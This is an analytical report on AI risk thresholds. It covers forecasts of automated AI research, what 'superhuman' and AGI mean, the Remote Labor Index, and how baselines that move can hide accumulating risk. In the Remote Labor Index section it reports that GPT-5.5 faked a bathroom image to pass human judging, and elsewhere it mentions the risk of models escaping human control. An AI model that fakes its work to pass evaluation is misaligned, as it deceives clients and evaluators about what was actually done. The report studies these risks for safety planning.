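Redwood calculates that, under this last and most demanding meaning, research would go about 2.15 times as fast, using an exponent of 0.55 for labour. But Redwood attributes only about two-thirds of AI progress to research, and the rest to larger training runs, which faster staff do not affect. Overall progress would therefore be about 1.75 times as fast (2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3).

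The choice of exponent matters a great deal. Redwood also considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table applies Redwood's method to those values and to the 0.4 from the earlier example, holding compute for experiments constant.

| Exponent on labour | Research speed, staff 4 times as fast | Overall progress, staff 4 times as fast | Research speed, staff 12 times as fast | Overall progress, staff 12 times as fast |
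|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 0.55 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 5.7 | 4.1 |

Redwood did not believe that staff were working four times as fast in this sense. Its best guess, held with low confidence, was about 1.55 times. By the same method, that would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. If it had believed the higher figure, it would have shortened its median forecast for when coding will be automated from four years away to about 1.3 years.

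It also disputed Anthropic's arithmetic. Anthropic had estimated that doubling overall progress would require about a fortyfold productivity gain, roughly ten times what it was seeing. Redwood's formula gives only 5.3-fold. The difference matters because Anthropic was using a doubling of progress as its threshold, and a company that expects to need a fortyfold gain will think it has much more time than one that expects to need fivefold.

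Kwa reached a higher estimate than Redwood by a different route. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helped with nothing else, then in a simple model each researcher becomes √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. With Redwood's exponent, research would then go about 1.77 times as fast. The estimate is about the same whether coding can replace other research work or only complements it. But it depends on the code being as useful as before, and AI may write more lines to do the same job, or people may ask it for programs they barely need. Kwa allowed for this by using a central estimate of about 2.5 times the productivity per researcher. Others at METR disagreed with the analysis.

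### Limits on compute, experiments and data

Scarce compute could also stop the feedback loop from accelerating. With a labour exponent of 0.4, doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies effective research effort by only 2^0.4, or about 1.32. Each doubling of software would then come sooner than the last only if it needed less than 1.32 times as much effort, instead of less than twice as much. In the earlier example, where each doubling needed 1.5 times as much effort as the last, the intervals would lengthen from 12 months to about 14 and then 16.

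Eth and Davidson consider two versions of this objection, that training a new model from scratch takes months and that improving algorithms often requires expensive experiments. They reply that better algorithms have historically made both training and experiments more efficient, so the same chips would support more of each as the loop continued. Companies also keep buying chips. Kwa estimates that compute triples each year. Using Redwood's exponents, that growth would raise research effort about 1.6-fold annually even if the researchers got no faster.

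Neither reply shows that the workarounds would be enough. In September, Naam (2026) argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI could still automate only short pieces of the research process and that continued acceleration would need exponentially more compute and money, and saw no sign that progress was accelerating. Two months later, METR's measurement at Anthropic weakened the last point but not the others. METR found no bottleneck likely to stop progress within 12 months, but it was not confident of this because its view had changed several times during the investigation.

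The data objection is partly about supply and partly about what AI can learn from tasks with clear scores. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who now expects superintelligence by 2030, answers both parts in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He and a Princeton student compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, and that most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and synthetic data. AI researchers already do this work, so AI systems could plausibly take it over.

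Patel argues that AI research has good automatic measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Cindy Wu, a critic, replied that the hard part is mostly defining a measure that can't be gamed. Patel's argument is stronger for the methods used to train today's models, where prediction error has been a reliable guide, than for abilities that nobody yet knows how to score. Patel's own example is that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't do a video editor's job.

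### Erdil's longer forecast

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the loop is possible but probably won't run for long. He discussed it with Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, in a November conversation hosted by Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil said an explosion driven by software alone would require AI systems to become vastly better at using a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed stock of real-world data. The improvement would have to continue through many orders of magnitude, giving perhaps ten years of progress in six months. He gave this a 10 to 20 per cent chance over the next three years, though he thought the evidence too thin for much confidence. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 per cent.

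Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. But a developer planning safeguards has to take a 10 per cent chance of such an event seriously, and both men agreed that the world needs a workable plan either way.

Erdil has also been too cautious in predicting AI progress before. In 2025 he told Transformer that AI was very far from doing even fairly simple software engineering on its own. By mid-2026, according to Kwa, people at Anthropic wrote very little code by hand. But Erdil's doubts about the loop don't depend on that prediction, because software engineering could become fully automatic while experiments still limited the research.

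### Could misuse come first?

Some people accept the feedback loop argument but still think automated AI research should not come first. A biological or cyber catastrophe could need only one capable model and one malicious user, even if nobody has automated AI research.

Events in 2026 partly support this view. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* recounts that Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview so dangerous in cybersecurity that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. In the same month, Anthropic reported that AI was well short of doubling the pace of the company's progress. Anthropic therefore treated the cyber danger as urgent while judging the danger from automated research to be some way off. Sceptics reply that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos on a range of cyber tests, and that its launch caused no catastrophe.

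Misuse may well be the first danger to arrive, but automated research is more likely to change how soon the other dangers arrive, including misuse. A company that focused only on misuse might build good defences against today's attacks and then have a few weeks to prepare for much worse ones, while a company that watched only for automated research could suffer a disaster from a model that was no use as a researcher.

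### Evidence that would separate these views

A single jump in the pace of progress is weak evidence for the loop. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. Companies began training models to reason at length at roughly that time, so the new method could explain the jump without the loop. If the loop is accelerating, the pace should keep rising from year to year, even when compute grows no faster than usual. The pace should level off if experiments are the bottleneck, even as AI researchers improve, and the companies with the most chips should pull ahead.

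Companies could test this more directly by giving two similar research teams the same AI systems but different compute budgets. The difference in their results would help show how much compute limits them. Kwa suggests looking at how researchers divide their time. If AI makes coding much faster and researchers spend far less of their day on it, other work is holding them back. Redwood wants careful surveys, ideally run by outsiders, of employees who understand exactly which kind of productivity they are estimating. Anthropic and its competitors hold most of this evidence, and Anthropic removed much of it from METR's published report.

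Another sign would be whether AI systems that improve quickly on easily scored tasks also improve at work that is hard to score. METR's measurement at Anthropic covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the general gain. Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on the video-game platform Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Both could happen without full automation of AI research, so they would not settle his disagreement with Kokotajlo. If a company's AI systems ran the whole research process for several months, and progress sped up each month on the same chips, that would be strong evidence against Erdil's view.

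The case for putting misuse first depends instead on whether a model that can't automate AI research gives decisive help in a catastrophic attack or a serious attempt at one.

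## What does "superhuman" mean, and why does the bar keep moving?

Many thresholds and forecasts compare AI systems with people. A company might promise stronger safeguards once a model becomes "superhuman" at hacking, meaning better than humans. The promise is incomplete until the company says which humans it means. They could be average members of the public, trained professionals, the best individual in the world, a whole organisation, or people who use AI. A rule limiting how far AI may exceed human ability would also need to specify which humans.

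### One model, several verdicts

In a hypothetical example, a model solves 60 per cent of the problems on a computer security test. Experts solve an average of 40 per cent without AI and 65 per cent with last year's model. The model is therefore superhuman by 20 points compared with unaided experts, but falls 5 points short of experts using last year's model.

Both comparisons are correct, and they are useful for different purposes. To find out whether the model could stand in for a scarce specialist, a company should compare it with unaided experts. If the company is considering leaving its security to the model alone, it should compare the model with experts who use AI, because the model would replace them. The table adds other comparisons, which are also invented.

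| Who else takes the test | Score | Is a model that scores 60% superhuman? |
|---|---|---|
| Median adult | 5% | Yes |
| Average expert without AI | 40% | Yes |
| Two such experts pooling their answers | 64% | No |
| Average expert with last year's model | 65% | No |
| Best expert without AI | 70% | No |
| Security company with 50 specialists | 90% | No |

Two experts who each solve 40 per cent of problems would together solve 64 per cent (1 − 0.6²), if they succeed independently and can recognise a correct answer. Real experts tend to get stuck on the same problems, so pooling would usually help less than this. But an organisation has specialists and equipment that two people lack.

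Researchers have chosen comparisons from across this range. Much of their work concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI with roughly human abilities across many tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, using the same instructions and tools. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "AGI" for a system about as intelligent as the median human, and points out that the first such system will be superhuman at many tasks. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) reserves "superintelligence" for systems that, among other things, beat teams of experts at every kind of task tested, by a margin too large to be chance. But it also lets testers replace the human teams with the best automated systems available, so the bar could rise with each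 new AI system.

Whether a model counts as superhuman also depends on the conditions of the test. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had beaten every candidate who had taken its two-hour engineering hiring test. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two-thirds*, the model did this by exploring several solutions in parallel and picking the best, and it only tied with the best candidate without that method. No human candidate can work this way, but someone using the model can have it do so.

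### Four ways to raise the bar

People raise the bar for AI in at least four ways. They decide that a task never needed intelligence, compare the system with more capable humans, let the humans in the comparison use AI, or point to whatever the system still does badly. Each can be reasonable, depending on what the comparison is for.

The "AI effect" is the habit of deciding that a task doesn't require intelligence once a machine can do it. Chess is the usual example. Many people thought playing it well required general intelligence until computers became good at it. *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026), a comment in the journal *Nature* by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, criticises hypotheses that "retreat before each new success" as "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism".

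One of their examples is the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A machine passes it by seeming human in conversation. In March 2025, judges in such a test took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they did the actual humans, according to the extract in Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*. According to OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), the milestone went "whooshing by" and not much about the world changed.

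It can be reasonable to think less of a test after a machine passes it. Chess programs showed that searching through enormous numbers of moves could replace whatever general ability human players use. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* compares AI to computer graphics in the 1980s and 1990s, when people noticed what one year's images lacked only after seeing the next year's. The essay also mentions that when OpenAI launched GPT-5, its chief executive, Sam Altman, named continuous learning as the missing ingredient of AGI. The essay's author had never heard him point to that gap before. Altman may have been moving the bar, or may have learned something from the new model.

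For safety thresholds, though, the AI effect is almost always a mistake, because the harm does not depend on whether the system is really intelligent. A program that breaks into a power station by trying millions of passwords does as much damage as one that understands how the station works.

Comparing models with more skilled people is reasonable when the higher threshold marks a different danger, as with Anthropic's separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. But if a company promises safeguards once a model matches the average professional, then says, after a model has done so, that it meant the best professionals, it has broken its promise, even if the new threshold is sensible.

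Comparing AI with humans who use AI is a good way to find out whether people still add anything. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, expects people and AI together to outperform either alone at first. He told Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, that using AI alone will eventually be more efficient, as happened in chess. But the comparison is a misleading measure of how dangerous AI has become overall, because the humans' score rises with every better model they use. In the example above, 25 of the experts' 65 points come from using last year's model. A company that called the new model "not yet superhuman" for scoring 60 would be counting AI's earlier progress as human ability.

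The last way of raising the bar is to point to AI systems' weaknesses, which are plentiful because their abilities are so uneven, or "jagged". In mid-2026, models could do in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time video game, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Such gaps are a fair objection to a claim that a system is *generally* superhuman, and they also matter if the weak ability is one needed to cause a catastrophe. But they don't refute a claim about one dangerous ability, because a model that can't transcribe music may still be an excellent hacker. An average score hides these differences, since a model could score 60 per cent by solving every problem of six kinds and none of four others.

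### Levels and scores

One way to stop the bar from moving is to define it precisely in advance. A precise definition is badly needed for "AGI", which *Keep the Future Human* (2023) applies to systems at the level of the average human, systems at expert level with limited autonomy, and systems that do roughly all intellectual work at or beyond expert level.

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a six-level scale, from no AI at Level 0 to superhuman AI at Level 5. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) summarises the middle levels as percentiles of skilled adults. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an "Expert" system the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a superhuman system outperforms all humans. Morris and colleagues graded narrow and general systems separately, so the Go program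 AlphaGo was a Virtuoso at one game while no general system had reached that level.

Percentiles make the comparison much more exact. Suppose the unaided experts' scores in the example follow a bell curve with an average of 40 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 points. A model that scores 60 is two standard deviations above the average and better than about 98 per cent of the experts, so it would count as Expert on that test and narrowly miss Virtuoso. To count as superhuman, it would have to beat the best expert, who scored 70. But a percentile scale stays fixed only if the testers also decide whether the skilled adults may use AI. If they may, the 90th percentile in 2026 is a much higher bar than it was in 2023.

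*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI systems with a single well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten abilities, each worth 10 per cent, following a theory that psychologists developed from over a century of ability testing. The abilities include mathematics, reading and writing, reasoning, working memory and the long-term storage of new information. A system that matches the adult on all ten scores 100 per cent. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

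Hendrycks and colleagues' definition has a fixed reference point and explicitly excludes a "superhuman aggregate" of the combined knowledge of all educated people. Testers can use the best assessments available, so the definition can outlast any particular benchmark.

The score was not designed to detect superhuman ability, however, and would make a poor safety threshold. Each ability earns at most 10 points, so a system that was better than every living mathematician would score no higher for mathematics than one that had mastered the algebra and calculus an educated adult knows. A system could also be extremely dangerous with a low score. The best hacker in the world could not score above 90 per cent if it were unable to store new memories, and it might score far less.

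### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft had a financial reason to settle what AGI means. For years, their partnership included a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, so OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early and Microsoft from a delay. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the clause's wording changed.

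OpenAI's 2018 charter described AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This wording doesn't specify which humans, how much work counts as "most", or whether the humans may use AI. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have achieved AGI when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. That figure is easier to check than the charter's wording, but it measures commercial success. A chatbot with modest abilities could meet it with enough customers, while a dangerous model might not if nobody sold it.

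In October 2025 the companies changed the arrangement again, so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI, according to Microsoft (2025). Microsoft would also lose less from a declaration, because its rights to models and products would continue through 2032 even if OpenAI achieved AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026 the companies said their definition and process had not changed. Two months later they agreed that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to mean that the clause no longer applies.

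Over about three years, two companies with expert lawyers and a lot of money at stake went from a profit target to a panel of experts and then to calendar dates. Dates are easy to enforce and suit a licence, but they can't replace a capability threshold, because a dangerous ability may appear before or after any date the companies choose. The panel is more relevant to safety because it would have taken the final decision away from a company with an interest in the answer.

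### The 2026 argument over human-level AI

Chen and his colleagues argued in February 2026 that human-level AI had already arrived. According to Johnson's article for the University of California, they described three tiers of evidence. The first is roughly the ability to pass a Turing test. The second, the expert tier, includes gold-medal performance at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They concluded that the best language models had reached the first two tiers. *Turing cycles* (2026) replies that Chen and his colleagues slip from "general intelligence", which people have, to "AGI", a separate term with its own history.

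The argument resumed in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test.

Much of the evidence came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments whose goals a system must work out without instructions. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with software that kept its reasoning from one step to the next, but 62.7 per cent with the standard software that the test's organisers use for every company's models. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, Astra needed about half as many actions per level as human solvers. The organisers still said that mastering the test would not prove AGI, because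 closed puzzles leave out much of the real world's complexity. The standard software makes it easier to compare companies, but the higher score matters more for a safety threshold because an attacker would use whichever set-up worked best.

By November the best models had improved again, but opinions still differed. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published on One Useful Thing, the business professor Ethan Mollick defined AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done with a computer, and judged that Claude Fable 5.2 was "almost" there. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's own capability index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

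| Source | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | One well-educated adult, across ten abilities | GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025 |
| Chen and colleagues | Turing test, then experts, then rare scientific pioneers | First two tiers reached |
| One Useful Thing | Most experts, at most intellectual tasks on a computer | "Almost", for Fable 5.2 |
| Hong | Epoch's standard for its own employees | None of six models met it |

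These verdicts concern different models and different tests, so they conflict less than they seem. A model can win an olympiad medal, store no lasting memories and fall short as an employee. Anyone basing a safeguard on "human-level AI" would have to choose one of these comparisons, and the choice could change the date the safeguard takes effect by years.

### Humans who won't work without AI

Comparing AI with unaided humans keeps the bar from rising as AI improves, but it requires people willing to work without AI. METR (2026) found in February that such people were becoming hard to recruit.

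In an earlier trial, with data from the first half of 2025, METR found that AI made experienced software developers slower. In August 2025 it began a second trial with 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first. The developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. METR collected data on more than 800 tasks.

The raw results suggested that AI now saved developers time. The returning developers took about 18 per cent less time with AI, and the new ones about 4 per cent less. Both results are also consistent with AI having no effect. For returning developers, the confidence interval ran from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more.

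METR considers even these figures unreliable, mainly because developers avoided the condition without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done that way. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot when used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken.

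For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI. If AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others, it reduces the total from 40 hours to 30, a saving of 25 per cent. But if the developer leaves those five tasks out of the trial, the trial will show no saving.

METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured, and its *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method "now unreliable". METR is considering running shorter and better-paid experiments, having researchers choose the tasks, and assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. The last option would stop developers from withholding particular tasks, but it would probably deter even more of them from joining.

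The bias is dangerous because it can delay safeguards. Suppose a company has promised stronger safeguards once AI makes its researchers twice as fast. If the researchers who gain most from AI refuse to work without it, a trial will leave them out and make the threshold look further away than it is. The problem will probably get worse as people rely more on AI. One way around it is to record human performance once and compare every later model with that record.

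### The Remote Labor Index

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built a test of this kind from 240 freelance projects in fields including architecture, product design, video animation and data analysis. Each project consists of a client's brief, the necessary files and the finished product delivered by a paid professional. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project and more than 6,000 hours altogether. Human judges compare the AI's product with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

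The best AI agent scored 2.5 per cent when the index came out in October 2025. According to the Center for AI Safety, which helped create the index, Claude Opus 4.6 later scored 4.2 per cent, Opus 4.8 8.3 per cent and Fable 5 15.8 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3 per cent for that model, compared with 21.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 20.8 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. On 240 projects, that is a rise from 6 successes to about 99 in just over a year.

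The professionals' work did not change during that time, so a change in the human baseline can't explain the rise. If the index had compared each new model with freelancers using the latest AI, the score might have risen much less, and a reader could have concluded that the models had barely improved.

Some of the increase comes from better tools. For the mid-2026 results, the Center for AI Safety gave the models more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a second AI agent to criticise their drafts. It also allowed Fable 5 to spend $150 on each project, three times the usual budget. These changes make the index a less pure measure of the models themselves, but they don't change the standard the models have to meet.

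The index still depends on who judges the work. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human judges with an AI system, the AI judge agreed with them about older models but gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 per cent, nearly three times the 6.25 per cent the humans gave it for the same projects. In one case GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, and a judge had to open the underlying 3D model to notice.

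A fixed bar can also be the wrong one for a particular purpose. In the same autumn that agents scored 2.5 per cent on the index, Claude Opus 4.1 came close to matching professionals on GDPval, OpenAI's collection of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. Both tests use professionals as the standard, but according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, models did best on GDPval when they were given all the information they needed. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that the tasks in both tests are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession. Neither test measures help with weapons or cyberattacks. A developer that wanted an equally stable bar for those dangers would have to collect the human results separately, while it can still find experts willing to work without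 AI.

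## How does a threshold recede as AI systems improve?

The Remote Labor Index compares every model with the same finished work, so its standard stays fixed. Many safety thresholds instead compare a new model with existing tools, which now include other AI models. Each release can then raise the baseline for the next, so AI can become much more dangerous without any single model crossing the threshold.

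### What marginal risk is good for

Marginal risk is the risk a system adds to what its baseline already makes possible, whereas absolute risk is the total. A company has good reason to ask how much risk its model adds. Suppose a chatbot can explain how to make a simple poison, and most public libraries have a chemistry book that explains it too. Blocking the chatbot's answer would protect hardly anyone, because a poisoner could borrow the book.

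*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends measuring marginal risk, the increase in risk due to AI, for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks. Criminals would attack computers anyway, so it makes little sense to attribute every attack to a model. This reasoning doesn't apply to dangers that AI creates, such as a system escaping human control, because without AI that risk would be zero. The paper also recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, since a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

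Marginal risk is also easier to estimate than absolute risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) of GovAI point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances. Nobody therefore has good evidence about their absolute probability, but a company can at least compare two models, or compare people who have a model with people who don't.

However, a model that adds no new ability can still add risk. Williams and colleagues list three conditions under which a second dangerous model would leave the risk of misuse unchanged. Attackers must already know about the first model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Suppose 100 people want to build a weapon, but only 30 of them have heard of a dangerous open model and can run it. If a company then puts an equally capable model into a popular app without safeguards,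 the number who can get help rises from 30 to 100.

Other harms grow with the number of users or models. Bad health advice reaches more people if a second company starts giving it. If one model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one of two such models escapes is nearly 2 per cent. The argument that "this was already available" is therefore strongest for misuse that needs only one source of help, when everyone who wants that help can already get it.

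### Comparing AI with other AI

In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025), Jide Alaga and Michael Chen divide companies' baselines into two kinds. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023, so it stays fixed. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it rises with every more dangerous release.

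Alaga and Chen reviewed the companies' frameworks and found them inconsistent about which kind of baseline they used. They warn that with a post-AI baseline, each model may look only slightly riskier than the last while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* applies the same criticism to hacking and adds that this framing can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal.

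Vague wording can also make a threshold recede, even if a policy mentions no other model. A threshold might refer to "meaningful" help with a cyberattack. An assessor in 2023 might have counted working malicious code as meaningful help, while an assessor who sees models write such code every day might reserve the word for something more impressive.

### Why steady progress may never cross the line

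Suppose the best models improve by *g* points a year on some scale of dangerous ability, and a company's baseline is the best model of *L* years earlier. If the company's newest model scores *A*, the baseline scores *A* − *gL*. The gap between them is *gL*. If the company has promised stronger safeguards once its model beats the baseline by *m* points, the model crosses the threshold only if

*g* × *L* ≥ *m*.

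The model's actual ability, *A*, has dropped out.

If models improve by 14 points a year and the baseline trails by half a year, the gap is always 7 points, so no model ever crosses a threshold set 10 points above the baseline. If the company instead fixed its baseline at the level of today's best model, a new model would cross the threshold after 10/14 of a year, or just under nine months.

| Years from now | Best model | Best model half a year earlier | Gap with moving baseline | Gap with fixed baseline |
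|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 93 | 7 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 110.5 | 103.5 | 7 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 114 | 107 | 7 | 14 |
| 3 | 142 | 135 | 7 | 42 |
| 5 | 170 | 163 | 7 | 70 |

After five years, the best model is 70 points more capable than today's, but a company using the moving baseline can still truthfully report that the model is only 7 points better than what was already available.

With the moving baseline, a model would cross the threshold only if progress sped up to 20 points a year or the lag grew to almost nine months. The threshold could still detect a sudden jump in ability, but it would miss steady growth. It would also make the newest model look safer when competitors catch up faster. If they trail by three months instead of six, the gap shrinks to 3.5 points, even though more companies now have the dangerous ability.

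The size of each release also matters. A company that improves its model by 12 points in one release crosses the 10-point threshold. If it instead makes two releases of 6 points each, and the first becomes part of the baseline before it tests the second, it never crosses the threshold. This can happen unintentionally, since frequent releases tend to make each step smaller. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it could develop and deploy better models more often than ever.

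Thresholds that use ratios have the same weakness. One of the cyber thresholds set by Magic, an AI coding company, is a tenfold reduction in what it costs a malicious expert to find unknown software flaws or break critical infrastructure. Suppose such an attack costs $1 million without AI, and AI makes it four times cheaper each year. AI would cross the threshold in the second year if the baseline were the original cost. If the baseline were the cost with tools from six months earlier, each new model would only halve it, and none would come near a tenfold reduction even though the attack would cost less than $1,000 after five years.

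### How small increases add up

Suppose a company makes ten releases, each 10 per cent riskier than the last, and counts an increase in risk as significant only if it is at least 50 per cent. If the company compares each release only with the one before, none crosses that threshold, even though the risk after the tenth is about 2.6 times (1.1¹⁰) what it was at the start. The fifth release would cross it if compared with the starting point, because the risk by then is about 1.6 times the original.

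The steps also get bigger. The first release adds 10 per cent of the original risk and the tenth adds about 24 per cent, although the company would describe both as a 10 per cent increase. Stating increases in absolute terms would reveal this growth but would not stop risk from accumulating, because ten steps of 10 per cent of the original risk would still double it.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include several of the companies that write these thresholds, acknowledged the problem in June 2025 and called it "risk creep". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk, as a constant percentage increase would. It still supports comparing models to estimate what a particular release adds.

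A different problem arises when several companies are dangerous at once. The LessWrong forum post *marginal risk is bs* objects that institutions use marginal risk to justify unacceptable risks. One commenter assumed that each developer's marginal risk would be a third to a tenth of the total if there were three to ten leading developers. Another disagreed and asked readers to imagine three developers, each with an independent risk of 80 per cent.

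If each of the three developers independently has an 80 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 per cent. With only two developers it would still be 96 per cent. Each developer could therefore say correctly that it adds only 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total. If each had a 1 per cent chance instead, the total would be just under 3 per cent and each would add almost a full point. Marginal risk is therefore a fair measure of a company's share when the total risk is low, but it shrinks towards zero as catastrophe becomes likely.

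Courts have faced this problem before. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have become ill even without exposure at that mine. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold every owner liable.

A company could use this excuse before any rival has released a model, since it might count the models it expects competitors to build, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out. Each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

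### What the companies wrote

According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), inconsistent baselines are widespread in the industry. The table compares several wordings from 2025 and 2026.

| Company and threshold | Baseline | Does it move? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, known biological and chemical weapons | "Tools available in 2021" | No |
| OpenAI, High level for cyberattacks | "Existing bottlenecks" | Possibly, as it has no date |
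| Anthropic, novel chemical and biological weapons | "Best AI models as of 2023" | No |
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | None stated | Depends on the assessor |
| Meta, all catastrophic scenarios (2025) | A world without "this particular model" | Yes |
| Microsoft, all tracked capabilities | "Currently available" tools, including open models | Yes |
| Amazon, weapons and cyberattacks | Public research and "existing tools, such as internet search" | Probably |

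OpenAI's biological threshold is the clearest example of a dated baseline. It compares a novice who uses the model with a novice who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before chatbots such as ChatGPT existed. OpenAI kept this wording in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements. OpenAI also uses a dated baseline for AI research, comparing its researchers' output with their output in 2024.

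Under OpenAI's cyber threshold, a model reaches the High level if it "removes existing bottlenecks" to large-scale cyberattacks, but the threshold doesn't specify the date at which a bottleneck must exist to count. Suppose one model automates the search for vulnerable computers, and a year later another automates the theft of data from them. An assessor who counts only the bottlenecks that remain when the second model is assessed would credit it only with automating the theft, although an attacker using it would no longer face either obstacle. The wording may soon change, because OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

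A footnote to Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold gives "the best AI models as of 2023" as an example of a baseline for comparing new models. The fixed date keeps the baseline from rising with each release, but an example binds the company less than a rule would. The baseline is also a little higher than the one in Anthropic's original policy, which left out other companies' language models.

The choice of baseline year can matter as much as the decision to use a fixed year. If models had improved by 14 points a year, as in the earlier example, OpenAI's 2021 baseline would be 28 points below Anthropic's 2023 baseline. A company could use a fixed baseline and still weaken its threshold by choosing a later year at each revision.

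In 2025, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* used the most demanding comparison. A model reached the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" one of Meta's threat scenarios, meaning that the scenario would not occur without that particular model. Suppose two companies release equally capable models, and a terrorist could build a weapon with either. If one model were unavailable, the terrorist could use the other, so neither uniquely enables the attack. Under a literal reading of the test, a model with an equally dangerous rival can never reach the critical level. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the test, and Meta may have read it less strictly.

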